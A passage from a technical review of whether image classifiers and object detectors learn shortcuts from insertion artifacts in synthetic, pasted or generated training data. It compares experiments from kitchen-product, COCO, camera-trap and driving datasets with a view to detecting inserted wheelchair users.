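where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of training examples and D the average number of extra bits per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A complicated rule pays off once N exceeds the extra description cost divided by the saving per example. If it takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples.

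They tested this on handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into small and large. Each digit had a colour that partly predicted the answer, and some experiments also put a tiny watermark at the image's edge, chosen from a set of patterns specific to the image's source. With little data the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to the digit's shape. Where the watermarks helped predict the answer, still more data made the networks switch from shape to watermark. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

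If this carries over from digits to road scenes, which is a large step, adding data could stop a network from relying on a crude artifact such as a missing shadow, and later lead it to learn a subtle trace left by the generator. The theory also assumes that networks use one cue at a time, but the trained networks shifted gradually between cues and could mix them.

Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied images makes complex object features easier for a network to use, so it needs fewer examples to prefer them. Hermann and colleagues tested a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained only its final layer on Waterbirds. Pretraining helped, but changing the background's availability still affected which cue the network used. They also cite earlier work showing that networks trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture, so pretrained features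 don't necessarily favour shape.

### Synthetic origin as a cue

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) contains the closest published argument to the p and r calculation, though it concerns whole images. Suppose most photographs of landbirds show them on land and most photographs of waterbirds show them on water. To balance the dataset, developers generate images of the two rarer combinations until all four are equally common. Water alone no longer predicts the bird, but water in a generated image now predicts a landbird, and water in a real photograph still predicts a waterbird.

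A theorem shows that adding synthetic images cannot remove this dependence entirely, because the original imbalance remains among the real images. The theorem establishes that the cue exists, but not how strong it is or whether a network uses it.

Qraitem and colleagues plotted the internal features of networks trained on mixed data and found that real and generated images formed two separate clusters. In heatmaps, some networks also attended to generation errors, such as a dog's paw with three toes. They infer that the networks probably used artifacts to classify images. Separate clusters don't prove this, because differences between images can appear in a network's features without affecting its decisions. An earlier study of deer provides an example.

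### Simulated deer in camera-trap images

Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, used images from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. Only 44 of their 13,553 training images showed deer. They added simulated deer and tested the classifier on real ones, mostly at camera locations absent from the training data. The classifier received images cropped to the animal, so it didn't have to locate the animal itself, and its pretraining had excluded all animal images.

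Adding 120 simulated images cut the error on deer at new locations by 28%, and adding 100,000 cut it by 39%. In both cases, the average error on other species rose by less than half a percent. Adding 1.4 million cut the deer error by 88% but raised the error on other species by 13%, because the classifier labeled too many animals as deer. Variety in pose, lighting and 3D model helped, and simulated night images helped most.

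They also cut out the 44 real deer and pasted them onto empty camera-trap frames, which improved accuracy considerably. An even mix of pasted and simulated deer did best of the methods they compared at 100,000 images, with an error of 36% at new locations, 54% less than with recorded images alone. Some of the empty frames came from the test locations, so part of the benefit of pasting may come from familiar backgrounds.

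A higher share of deer in training can't explain all of this. When the researchers repeated the 44 real images, which raises that share without adding information, the results were worse than with no additions.

Beery and colleagues then plotted the activations in the network's last layer before the output. Simulated deer lay almost entirely apart from real deer, with only a few of each in the other cluster. With 100,000 simulated deer, the inserted share is 0.9996, and no other species was simulated, so every simulated animal was a deer. A classifier that fully exploited this would have gained nothing on real deer. But the network classified more real deer correctly than it did without the simulated ones, so it must have carried over some object features from the simulated deer to the real ones.

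The network may also have relied on traces of simulation. A simulated coyote would help test this, because a network that had learned to associate simulation with deer would classify it as a deer. The plot also can't show which differences separate the clusters, because the simulated scenes differed from the real ones in vegetation, light and fur.

A follow-up paper, *Image-to-Image Translation of Synthetic Samples for Rare Classes* (Lanzini and Beery, 2021), used a neural network to make the simulated images look more like the camera-trap footage. This mainly changed colour. For night images, the correlation between the brightness distributions of simulated and real images rose from 0.36 to 0.95, while texture hardly changed. Compared with training on real data alone, adding 10,000 untranslated images reduced the error on deer at new locations by 36%, and adding translated images reduced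 it by 48%.

Correcting the colour helped, perhaps by narrowing the domain gap, weakening a shortcut or both. But the texture was unchanged, so a network that used every available trace could still have told simulated from real deer, and correcting the colour should have helped it little.

### More recent results

Later work shows that synthetic images can help less than expected for reasons other than artifacts. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, 2026) started with 362 images of injuries simulated with actors and manikins. They used several generative methods to expand each class to 2,000 training images, then trained a small classifier on features from a frozen pretrained network. None of the methods consistently beat AugMix, which only applies ordinary distortions to the existing images.

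Many generated injuries looked plausible but were cleaner and easier to classify than real ones. A wheelchair detector trained on inserted users who are all upright, well lit and in full view could likewise fail on real users without having learned any artifacts. The injury experiment doesn't rule out a shortcut, though. Most images in every class were synthetic, so an artifact was little evidence for any class, but a network could still learn to associate the absence of artifacts with the class that had more real images.

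Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, names artifacts as a possible shortcut and guards against them by processing real and generated scans in the same way. The software blackens the area around the brain before resizing, because resizing first would leave an edge that could reveal whether a scan was real or generated. Adding as many filtered synthetic scans as there were real ones raised one network's accuracy by about one percentage point, but did not help a random forest, an older type of classifier. The study doesn't show that a classifier trained without the precaution would have learned the edge.

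## Experiments with pasted objects and their seams

The worry about seams comes from research on household objects. Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017), in *Cut, Paste and Learn*, trained a detector to find particular products in kitchens, using only images made by pasting. They reported that plain pasting left small errors at the objects' edges, and that the detector learned to rely on these errors and ignore the objects' appearance. Several later papers repeat this claim, but experiments since then have given conflicting results on how much seams matter, and hardly any used road scenes.

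### Household products in kitchens

Dwibedi and colleagues studied instance detection, in which a detector must find one specific product, such as one brand of cereal, and reporting another brand counts as a mistake. They started with photographs of 33 products, each taken from many angles. They used a network to cut out the products, then pasted them at random positions onto photographs of rooms to make about 6,000 training images. The test images were real photographs of kitchens containing 11 of the products.

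The researchers compared several ways of treating the edges of pasted objects. Gaussian blurring softens the border. Poisson blending keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels of the object but recomputes its colours to match the background at the border. Another version of the dataset mixed several kinds of blending. The researchers then produced each scene several times, changing only the blending. Finally, they added distractors, which are other products pasted in the same way but without a label, so the detector had to treat them as background.

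Kassel and Werman (2021), in *DeePaste*, retested most of these settings with newly generated images. They also tried their own method, in which an inpainting network fills a narrow band between the object and the background. The table shows the mAP on real kitchen images.

| Treatment of the edge | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian blurring | 68.9 | 69.8 |
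| Poisson blending | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Inpainted border | – | 73.7 |
| Several blends across the dataset | 72.4 | – |
| Several blends of each scene | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Several blends of each scene, including the inpainted border | – | 77.8 |
| Several blends of each scene, plus distractors | 76.2 | – |

Training on several copies of each scene, each with a different blending method, raised the mAP by about 8 points over plain pasting. Mixing blending methods accounted for 6.5 points of this gain, and repeating the same scenes accounted for 1.3. The two teams' results differ by less than 1 point in the settings they both tested, so the gain is unlikely to be chance.

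Suppose the detector has learned that a sharp step in brightness means "object". The blurred copy of the scene lacks that step but still has the cereal box and its training label, so the detector misses the box and the loss rises. A rule based on the box's printed design works in every copy. Varying the blend therefore makes any single kind of seam useless as a cue.

Even with mixed blending methods, a network could in principle learn to respond to seams of every kind, because every labelled product in the training images has a seam and, without distractors, the background has none. Mixing the methods makes that rule harder to learn, and distractors make it less accurate. But distractors also teach the detector to tell similar products apart, which helps in a real kitchen regardless of seams, so the 2.5 points they added can't all be credited to removing a shortcut.

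Poisson blending smooths the border, yet it scored 7.5 points lower than plain pasting, which fits the explanation badly. AP fell from 57.7 to 20.7 for one brand of rice but rose from 59.0 to 73.5 for a brand of popcorn. Kassel and Werman note that Poisson blending often hides large parts of the object, so it can evidently harm the object features more than the seam did.

These experiments don't separate an artifact shortcut from a domain gap, because all the training objects in the comparison were pasted and all the test objects were real. Varied blending should help a detector that relied on seams, but it should also help one that had properly learned to recognize the products and failed on natural edges because it had never seen them. Neither paper reports a test with edits that change only the artifacts, or with real objects cut out and pasted back in.

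The claim that the detector ignored the products' appearance is also too strong. All the products had seams, so seams could help the detector locate a product but not distinguish one product from another. With plain pasting, the AP for one brand of coffee creamer was 91.1, which the detector could not have reached without learning what the creamer looks like.

### General categories and the role of context

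Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, wrote that the main difficulty of pasting is stopping a detector from learning to "detect artefacts" instead of objects. They tried the method from the kitchen experiments on general categories, such as boats and sheep, where the detector has to recognise any member of the category. They cut out the labelled objects from 1,464 photographs in the PASCAL VOC 2012 dataset and pasted them at random places in other photographs. They tried several kinds of blending, with and without distractors, but no combination did better than training without pasted objects.

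The researchers suspected that the placement of the objects was the problem, so they built a context model, a network that takes the surroundings of a masked box as input and predicts which category of object, if any, belongs inside. The model scores 200 random boxes in each image, and the software pastes objects only into high-scoring boxes.

An extended version of the paper, *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid, 2018), tests whether random placement had failed because of artifacts or lost context. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of the 20 categories and tested it on untouched photographs.

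| Training data | Mean AP over 20 categories |
|---|---|
| No pasted objects | 58.0 |
| Objects pasted at random places | 56.9 |
| Objects enlarged and blended back into their own places | 59.7 |
| Objects pasted where the context model suggests | 64.0 |

The third row is close to a test with re-inserted real objects. The researchers cut out each object, enlarged it by 20% to 50% so that it covered the original, changed its colours slightly and blended it back in the same position. As a result, only the objects had artifacts around them. A detector that depended on these artifacts should have failed on untouched photographs, but the mean AP was slightly higher than without pasting.

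This is good evidence against a strong shortcut in that experiment, though a weak one could have gone undetected. The enlarged objects add variety, which may have offset a small loss. The researchers chose the blend at random for each object, so they had already applied the remedy from the kitchen experiments. The detector also resized its input to 300 by 300 pixels, which may have erased the finer seams.

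In an extreme case, they also removed every natural example of five categories and trained only on objects pasted at random places. The average score for the five categories fell from 50.7 to 33.8. It was 51.6 when the objects had artifacts but the right surroundings, so the wrong surroundings seem to explain most of the drop. Artifacts may still have contributed, because a detector that can't use the surroundings may rely more on the seam.

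*ContextShift* (2026) supports the idea that context matters whatever the seams look like. It moves objects onto other backgrounds at test time and measures how much detection worsens. It repeats the test with five degrees of blending, from raw pasting to strong colour matching. The size of the loss varied, but it depended on the background in much the same way each time.

*Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* (2025) is one of the few relevant studies that use driving images. It combines a model of plausible locations with X-Paste, which pastes generated objects without regard to the scene. Detection improved a little, although the frames still looked entirely unrealistic. The paper suggests the detector may only have learned more about where objects usually appear and how large they are. A developer who pastes wheelchair users into driving images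 could therefore gain something from plausible placement, even if the edges are crude.

### Crude pasting that worked

Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, improved object detection with randomly placed objects. They took two photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, resized and flipped each at random, and pasted a random subset of the objects from one onto the other. The resulting images could be unrealistic, with a giraffe beside a football player of the same height, for example, but box AP rose by 1.0 to 1.5 points for each of seven models. The gains were larger when they trained on only a tenth of the data.

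The method also raised mask AP for rare categories on LVIS, which has 1,203 categories, from 9.7 to 12.8 in one model and from 26.0 to 32.1 in a larger one. Ghiasi and colleagues report that softening the edges of the pasted objects made little difference, but they give no figures for this comparison. All these scores were measured on real photographs, so any harm from seams was smaller than the benefit of the extra objects. The detectors could still have used seams to some extent.

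In *Augmentation for small object detection* (2019), Kisantal, Wojna and colleagues copied objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels to other places in the same COCO photograph, changing their size and angle slightly. AP for small objects was 0.167 without pasting and 0.179 when the training data contained both the original and the pasted images. Showing the original images twice gave 0.173, so only about half of the gain came from pasting. Blurring the pasted edges reduced AP to 0.170 with a narrow filter and 0.173 with a wider one.

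Blurring is a poor test of seams on objects this small. A filter five pixels wide affects a two-pixel border inside the object, which makes up 36% of the area of an object 20 pixels square. The blur may have removed both a harmful cue and useful detail.

### A detector that scored higher on pasted objects

In a more direct test, Kisantal and colleagues trained a detector on images with pasted copies, leaving out the untouched versions. Its AP for segmenting small objects was 0.117 on ordinary validation images and apparently 0.161, or 38% higher, on validation images with pasted objects. They conclude that the detector had overfitted to pasted objects, and suspect that it picked up on imperfect masks and differences in brightness, which a network can easily detect.

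This comes closer to separating a shortcut from a domain gap than the kitchen experiments do. The pasted objects were copies of real ones in the same photographs, so they differed from the originals mainly in their artifacts. The training images also contained the originals, so the detector was trained on natural edges too.

However, the paper lacks an important control, because it doesn't report how a detector trained without pasting scored on the validation images with pasted objects. The researchers copied only objects that nothing covered and kept the copies clear of other objects and the image border, which may make them easier for any detector to find. If the detector trained without pasting also scored 38% higher on these images, the result wouldn't show whether the detector trained with pasting relied on artifacts, but a nearly unchanged score would be strong evidence of a shortcut.

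### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zamani and Abedini (2026) make the most explicit recent claim in *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection*. They trained YOLOv11 Nano, a detector with about 2.6 million parameters, to find small drones, and write that their experiments proved that the model tends to overfit to the artificial edges of pasted drones because of its low capacity.

Zamani and Abedini didn't test whether their detector overfits to the seams around pasted objects, and they trained only one size of model, so they can't show that capacity matters. Their evidence is that copy-paste scored lower than their own method, which stitches four images together and varies the brightness. On their hardest dataset, copy-paste scored 52.5 and their method scored 68.0. But they say the stitching teaches the detector about scale and context, and either could explain the difference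 without any overfitting to seams.

Copy-paste gave a higher mAP than no augmentation on three of Zamani and Abedini's four datasets. The mAP rose from 50.6 to 52.5, from 82.6 to 84.1 and, on foggy images, from 40.5 to 44.5. It fell from 79.9 to 78.3 on the fourth. In fog, the detector trained with copy-paste was precise but missed many drones, which Zamani and Abedini attribute to its reliance on sharp edges that fog removes. However, the detector trained without augmentation had a lower mAP on the same foggy images.

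A microscopy study offers a better controlled comparison, though its objects are viruses. *Bg-Mix* (Srivastava, Grah and colleagues, 2026) pasted them from one image onto the background of another. It tested hard and blurred edges in all 18 combinations of three ways to obtain the background and six ways to place the objects, and averaged each result over three training runs. Compared with training without pasting, pasting with hard edges raised mAP by 1.1 points on average and pasting with blurred edges raised it by 0.8. Hard edges did better than blurred ones in 11 of the combinations, worse in six and equally well in one. Either seams of this kind did no visible harm, or blurring didn't remove what was harmful about them.

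Two of the methods for obtaining a background remove the viruses already in the image and fill the gaps, either with black or by smooth interpolation. This leaves edited patches that contain no object, much like artifact-only edits. Both methods gained more on average (1.1 and 1.2 points) than cropping an empty square, which gained about 0.5. This difference would be expected if artifacts in the background weaken a shortcut, but it could also be explained by the cropped squares having to be enlarged to the full image size.

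Other recent papers discuss seams without isolating their effect. *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning* (2025) states that segmentation models can exploit the sharp edges of plain pasting. It reports that blending raised AP from 36.3 to 38.6, but both versions in that comparison adjust the lighting, so the gain doesn't measure the harm done by sharp edges. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) lists mismatched light and colour as known limits of its pasting but doesn't compare blending methods.

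In anomaly detection, where software learns what normal products look like, *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026) removed the step that softens pasted borders. Performance fell by 5.49% in one scenario and rose by 0.6% in another. The paper attributes the fall to the breaks at the borders, which is plausible but doesn't explain the small rise.

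### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares the five designs most relevant to seams. Inserted shares below 100% are estimates based on the descriptions of the methods.

| Study | Inserted share | Source of pasted objects | Effect of softening or varying the edges | Does it separate a shortcut from a domain gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwibedi and colleagues | 100% | Another dataset | +3.0 points with Gaussian blurring, +7.8 with several blends of each scene | No |
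| Dvornik and colleagues, enlarged objects | About 100% | The same place in the image | Not compared | Partly: it makes a strong shortcut unlikely |
| Kisantal and colleagues | About 33% | The same image | −0.6 to −0.9 points | Partly: the pasted validation set lacks a control |
| Ghiasi and colleagues | Perhaps 33% | The same dataset | About none | No |
| Srivastava and colleagues | About 50% | The same dataset | −0.3 points on average | No |

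Dvornik and colleagues attribute the failure of random placement to the difference between detecting instances and detecting categories. A detector for one cereal box needs only that box's appearance, while a detector for boats also benefits from context, such as the water around them. This may explain their results on PASCAL VOC, but Ghiasi and colleagues also worked with general categories, and random placement improved their results.

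The results conflict most sharply on COCO, where both groups used the Mask R-CNN detector. Random pasting lowered its AP from 38.6 to 36.9 for Dvornik and colleagues, but raised it from 47.2 to 48.2 for Ghiasi and colleagues. Ghiasi and colleagues trained for much longer, up to 576 passes through the data, and their gains grew with more training. They also saw gains with the usual 24 or 36 passes, so training length can explain the size of the benefit but probably not why Dvornik and colleagues saw harm. The growing gains are also evidence against a shortcut that strengthens during training. Ghiasi and colleagues also varied the size of whole images, while Dvornik and colleagues only flipped them, but neither group tested whether this explains the conflicting results.

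The effect of pasting also depends on the type of model. On the same virus images, ordinary copy-paste lowered the mAP of Mask R-CNN by 0.2 and 1.8 points on two datasets, but raised that of another detector, RTMDet-Ins, by 2.2 and 2.6. Seams alone can't explain this difference, because both detectors were trained with the same pasting method. None of these studies tested whether small versions of a model rely on seams more than large ones, so that question is still open.

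Where the objects come from could be more important. The kitchen products came from a different dataset than the rooms, so their light, sharpness and noise could differ from the background across the whole object. Blurring the border does not remove these differences. Kisantal and colleagues copied objects within one photograph, so the camera and light were the same. Ghiasi and colleagues found no benefit from pasting objects from a separate, unlabelled collection into COCO, but a model had labelled those objects, and errors in its labels could explain the result equally well. A developer who pastes wheelchair users from web photographs into dashcam images risks much the same mismatch between object and background as the kitchen researchers did.

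The share of training objects that were pasted fits the pattern best. Softer or more varied edges clearly helped only when every training object was pasted. By the earlier odds calculation, an ideal classifier would in that case reject any object without an artifact. At a share of one third, the lack of an artifact lowers the odds by only a third. Results from Kisantal and colleagues provide some support. When they pasted each small object once, twice or three times, the pasted share was 33%, 50% and 60%, and the AP for segmenting small objects was 0.124, 0.119 and 0.113. They name the falling proportion of original objects as a possible cause, but also the crowding of the images, which increased at the same time.

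A developer's dataset with 900 inserted wheelchair users and 100 real ones would be closer to those in the kitchen experiments than to those in the COCO experiments. Varying the blend is an easy precaution there, as long as it leaves the wheelchair itself intact. Dvornik and colleagues' results with enlarged objects show that a high inserted share doesn't have to cause harm, at least when the blends vary and the objects stay in their natural places. None of these studies varied the blend and the inserted share together, which would test this explanation directly.

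## Experiments with rendered and generated objects in road scenes

More realistic insertion seems to produce detectors that work better on real roads, but the improvement is small. In the most careful comparison, simply projecting 3D models into the camera images gave most of the benefit of a full generative method, at least after a short training run. None of the researchers directly tested whether their detectors relied on insertion artifacts, so the evidence on shortcuts is indirect.

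### How Dream4Drive builds its training data

Zeng and colleagues tested their method, Dream4Drive, on nuScenes, which has 28,130 training samples, each with images from six cameras. They added 420 edited samples, equal to 1.5% of the original training set.

The researchers used a multimodal language model to search the 700 training videos for a free, straight path in front of, behind or beside the recording vehicle, and to propose a starting position for the new object. They chose seven scenes, checked the positions by hand and corrected the object's heading. They then made ten versions of each scene, one for each class in the benchmark, using a single 3D model per class. A diffusion model redrew all the camera views with the object in them. Each version is a video of 33 frames, six of which went into the training data, for a total of 7 · 10 · 6 = 420 frames. The process took under three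 hours, including about five minutes of human work.

For comparison, the researchers also projected their 3D models straight into the original images, without redrawing anything. They call this naive insertion.

### Why equal training length matters

Zeng and colleagues argue that earlier studies of generated driving data made an unfair comparison. Those studies trained one detector on generated images and then on real ones, and compared it with a detector trained only on real images for half as many epochs, or passes through the data. A detector that hasn't finished learning will usually improve with more training, even if the extra images add nothing new.

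Training length has a large effect on these comparisons. With small images (256 by 512 pixels), a detector trained only on real data reached an mAP of 34.5 after the standard number of epochs and 38.4 after twice as many. SubjectDrive, one of the earlier generators, reached 38.1 with the longer training, so it appears to add 3.6 points over the first real-data score but falls 0.3 below the second. With the same change of baseline, Panacea, another generator, goes from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 1.3. Dream4Drive's gain over real data shrinks from 1.6 points with standard training to 0.3 with double.

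The comparison with naive insertion used larger images (512 by 768 pixels). In the table, NDS is the benchmark's overall detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position, heading and speed. AMOTA measures how well the system follows objects from frame to frame, averaged over confidence thresholds. Higher values are better in every column.

| Training length | Training data | mAP | NDS | AMOTA | Tracking recall |
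|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Real only | 36.1 | 47.9 | 32.8 | 44.0 |
| Standard | Naive insertion | 40.1 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| Standard | Dream4Drive | 40.7 | 52.0 | 37.9 | 46.9 |
| Double | Real only | 42.2 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 50.7 |
| Double | Naive insertion | 42.9 | 54.0 | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| Double | Dream4Drive | 43.6 | 54.3 | 42.6 | 51.8 |
| Triple | Real only | 43.1 | 53.6 | 41.3 | 52.4 |
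| Triple | Naive insertion | 43.1 | 54.2 | 42.2 | 51.8 |
| Triple | Dream4Drive | 44.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 52.5 |

With standard training, naive insertion added 4.0 points of mAP and Dream4Drive added 4.6. Doubling the training on real data alone added 6.1 points, more than either insertion method. Most of the gain from insertion disappeared with longer training. After three times the standard training, naive insertion no longer improved mAP and slightly lowered tracking recall, while Dream4Drive still added 1.4 points.

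The choice of scenes probably doesn't explain these differences. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two other sets of scenes, Dream4Drive's mAP changed by at most 0.2.

Naive insertion did better than Dream4Drive on one measure, the average error in the heading of objects, after both double training (37.5 against 39.4) and triple training (38.9 against 40.1). Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is because a projected model lines up exactly with its label.

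### What a higher score can show

Both methods of insertion had a positive net effect on real images with standard training. This doesn't mean that the detector learned no artifacts. As a simplification, let b be the benefit of the extra objects, g the loss from the domain gap and s the loss from relying on artifacts. The change in the score is then

change = b − g − s

Dream4Drive's 4.6-point gain could mean that b − g = 4.6 and s = 0, or that b − g = 7.6 and s = 3. In the second case, the detector would lose three points to a shortcut but still improve overall.

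The advantage over naive insertion has the same problem. If b is the same for both methods, the difference between them is

(g_naive − g_Dream4Drive) + (s_naive − s_Dream4Drive) = 0.6

Zeng and colleagues attribute the 0.6-point advantage to realism, such as the shadows and reflections that naive insertion lacks. But missing shadows can hurt performance either by widening the domain gap or by strengthening a shortcut, and reducing either effect could account for the whole advantage.

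A better reason to think that artifacts did little harm here is that the inserted share was tiny. Each class received only 42 inserted examples. Even if a class had just 4,200 real ones, its inserted share would be about 1%, and by the earlier odds calculation a shortcut would hardly affect real objects. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about a dataset in which 90% of the wheelchair users are inserted.

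Zeng and colleagues also tested a detector trained on real data on a redrawn copy of the whole validation set. It scored an mAP of 36.1 on the real images but only 24.4 on the redrawn ones. Lost detail, slightly misplaced objects and traces of the generator could all have contributed to the drop. A small number of redrawn images can evidently be useful for training even when a detector performs much worse on such images than on real ones.

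### Position, distance, source and amount

The researchers varied where they inserted objects and where the 3D models came from. They used standard training in all of these tests. Training this way on real data alone gave an mAP of 36.1.

| What varied | mAP |
|---|---|
| Side of the vehicle | front 40.2, back 40.2, left 40.2, right 39.8 |
| Distance | close 39.7, middle 40.3, far 40.5 |
| Source of the 3D model | Trellis 39.8, Hunyuan3D 40.2, their own 40.7 |

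Even the worst choice kept 3.6 of the 4.6 points. Objects on the left helped more than objects on the right, particularly with heading, where the average error was 45.7 for the left and 51.4 for the right. Zeng and colleagues think this is because most vehicles in the dataset appear on the left. They suggest that close objects helped least because they hide other objects, and that distant ones helped most because they are hard to detect. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

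The source of the 3D models mattered about as much as the redrawing. Redrawn scenes with objects from Trellis, the general 3D generator whose style didn't match driving footage, scored slightly lower than naive insertion (39.8 against 40.1). Hunyuan3D builds a model from a single view and often leaves it incomplete, while the researchers' own pipeline generates several views first. Zeng and colleagues note that their result agrees with R3D2 (Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2025), which uses a diffusion model to insert 3D objects into driving simulations. They conclude that objects taken from the same dataset reduce the domain gap. But a style that is wrong across the whole object would also be an easy cue to learn, so either the domain gap or this shortcut could explain the scores.

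Adding more inserted data made the detector worse. Increasing the number of scenes from seven to 35 lowered the mAP from 40.7 to 39.7 with standard training, from 43.6 to 42.3 with double training and from 44.5 to 43.6 with triple training. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. A shortcut would produce the same pattern, because artifacts predict the label better as the share of inserted data rises, but that share was still small here.

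The content of the extra data also mattered. The mAP was 40.4 with 840 samples from 14 scenes, and 41.2 with the original 420 samples plus 420 copies restyled to look like rain or night. Like the varied blends in the kitchen experiments, restyling may have made the traces of insertion less regular. It may also simply have prepared the detector for rain and darkness.

### The same generator in different places

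*Scene-Aware Location Modeling for Data Augmentation in Automotive Object Detection* comes closer to isolating one cause. The researchers kept the inpainting model the same and changed only how they chose where to place new objects. Their main experiments used nuImages, a set of 67,279 training images from the company behind nuScenes.

Their location model picks a class and then a distance at which real objects of that class occur. It looks for free ground at about that distance and draws the object's height and width from the statistics of real objects. The researchers compared this with inserting objects at random places, replacing existing objects with generated ones, and X-Paste, which ignores the scene. The table shows mAP on real images.

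| Inserted objects | 800 × 456 pixels | 1600 × 900 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 50.4 |
| Inpainted over existing objects | 38.5 | 50.7 |
| Inpainted at random places | 38.2 | 51.3 |
| Pasted at random places (X-Paste) | 38.2 | 51.5 |
| Inpainted at plausible places | 39.2 | 52.0 |

At the lower resolution, putting objects in plausible places added 1.4 points, twice as much as replacing existing objects (0.7). At full resolution, plausible placement added 1.6 points and replacement added 0.3.

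The random and plausible placements used the same generator, so their artifacts should be similar. The difference of 1.0 points at low resolution and 0.7 at full resolution must then come mainly from the objects' location and size. Random placement would produce this difference if it deprived the detector of context cues. The comparison doesn't rule out a shortcut that reduced both detectors' performance by the same amount.

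More surprisingly, X-Paste's crude cut-outs worked as well as inpainted objects when both were placed at random, even though the inpainting model had been fine-tuned on driving images to match their contrast and saturation. Better blending brought no visible benefit, but the two methods also differed in the number and size of the objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism.

The objection about training length also applies here. With insertion, each epoch contained all the real images and an equal number of edited ones. If the detector without insertion trained for the same number of epochs, it had half as many training steps. The gains over training on real images alone may therefore be overstated, but this doesn't affect the comparison between placements.

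### Virtual pedestrians with a learned appearance

In *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025) rendered one to five 3D pedestrians into each of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, using the dataset's stereo data to find free ground. The pedestrians looked plainly artificial, so the researchers trained a generator to alter the images and a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the results from real photographs. The generator learned to produce images that the discriminator would classify as real.

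An ordinary version of this method erased the inserted pedestrians. According to Savkin and colleagues, the discriminator easily recognised them as foreign, and the generator could fool it by painting them out. This shows that a network can readily detect inserted objects when doing so helps with its training task. The discriminator may have been able to identify the edited images without insertion artifacts, though, because those images also contained more pedestrians than the real ones.

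The researchers solved the problem with two discriminators, one that saw only pedestrians and one that saw only the rest of the image. The generator could then improve the light and colour of the pedestrians but gained nothing by removing them.

They trained Mask R-CNN, which outlines individual objects, on the resulting data and tested it on 500 real images. Compared with training on the original Cityscapes images, average precision rose from 33.0 to 35.6 for people and from 31.8 to 32.6 across all classes. A second model, DeepLabv3, labels every pixel and is scored by the overlap between predicted and true areas. Its overlap for people barely changed (77.1% to 77.3%), while the average over all classes fell from 75.6% to 75.3%.

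Savkin and colleagues didn't report results for a detector trained on the rendered pedestrians without the generator's improvements, so it's unclear whether the learned appearance helped. The 2.6-point gain for people may come from the additional pedestrians alone.

### An attempt to remove the traces of editing

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tried to remove the traces of editing from images so that a detector wouldn't learn them. They used close-up photographs of military vehicles, not road scenes, and the software added camouflage to vehicles already in the picture.

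The training set contained 360 images of 15 vehicle types without camouflage. A detector trained on these alone reached an mAP of 86.6 on similar test images, but only 56.8 on 303 real images of camouflaged vehicles. When the editing model FLUX.2 added camouflage to a quarter of the training images, the mAP on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 61.4. With another editor, Qwen Image Edit, it rose to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the images gave 62.6, so the FLUX.2 camouflage helped no more than crudely hiding parts of the vehicle.

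Stein and colleagues noticed that FLUX.2 drew the camouflage more sharply than the rest of the photograph and worried that the detector might learn this difference. They tried a Gaussian blur to even out the sharpness, and a second pass through a diffusion model to match noise, texture and colour. The table gives the mAP on real camouflaged vehicles, averaged over three training runs.

| Share of edited images | Unprocessed | Blurred | Second diffusion pass |
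|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61.4 | 59.5 | 54.9 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 54.9 | 43.1 |
| 75% | 48.6 | 49.3 | 52.2 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 31.4 | 34.0 |

Blurring made no measurable difference. At a share of 25%, the score dropped by 1.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation across runs (5.2 points without processing and 3.1 with blurring). The second pass lowered the score at 25% and 50% and raised it at higher shares. The figure of 52.2 is doubtful because the same detector scored lower on each of the three types of camouflage separately. Removing visibly faulty images, about a tenth of the total, didn't help either.

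When all images were edited, the detector's score fell to 30.0, which a domain gap explains at least as well as a shortcut does. Stein and colleagues state that the detector had overfitted to generation artifacts that real images lack, and its score on real vehicles without camouflage was even lower (28.4). But they didn't test this explanation, and blurring the images hardly changed the result, so sharpness can't have been the main problem. The artifacts also appeared on all 15 vehicle types, so they could help the detector find a vehicle but not name its type, which is the hard part in these close-ups. FLUX.2 also followed its instructions poorly and preserved the vehicles' shape less well than Qwen did.

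### Results for rare classes

Results for rare classes are more informative than an average, because a shortcut should do most damage where the inserted share is high.

Dream4Drive's published results by class are hard to interpret. The figures for standard training average 40.1, which is the score reported for naive insertion, while Dream4Drive's reported score is 40.7, so the figures may be those of naive insertion. After triple training, AP rose by 4.1 points for buses, 3.6 for trailers and 3.2 for construction vehicles, but fell by 1.5 for bicycles and 1.1 for barriers. Bicycles had gained 3.4 points after double training, so a change of a few points in one class may be noise.

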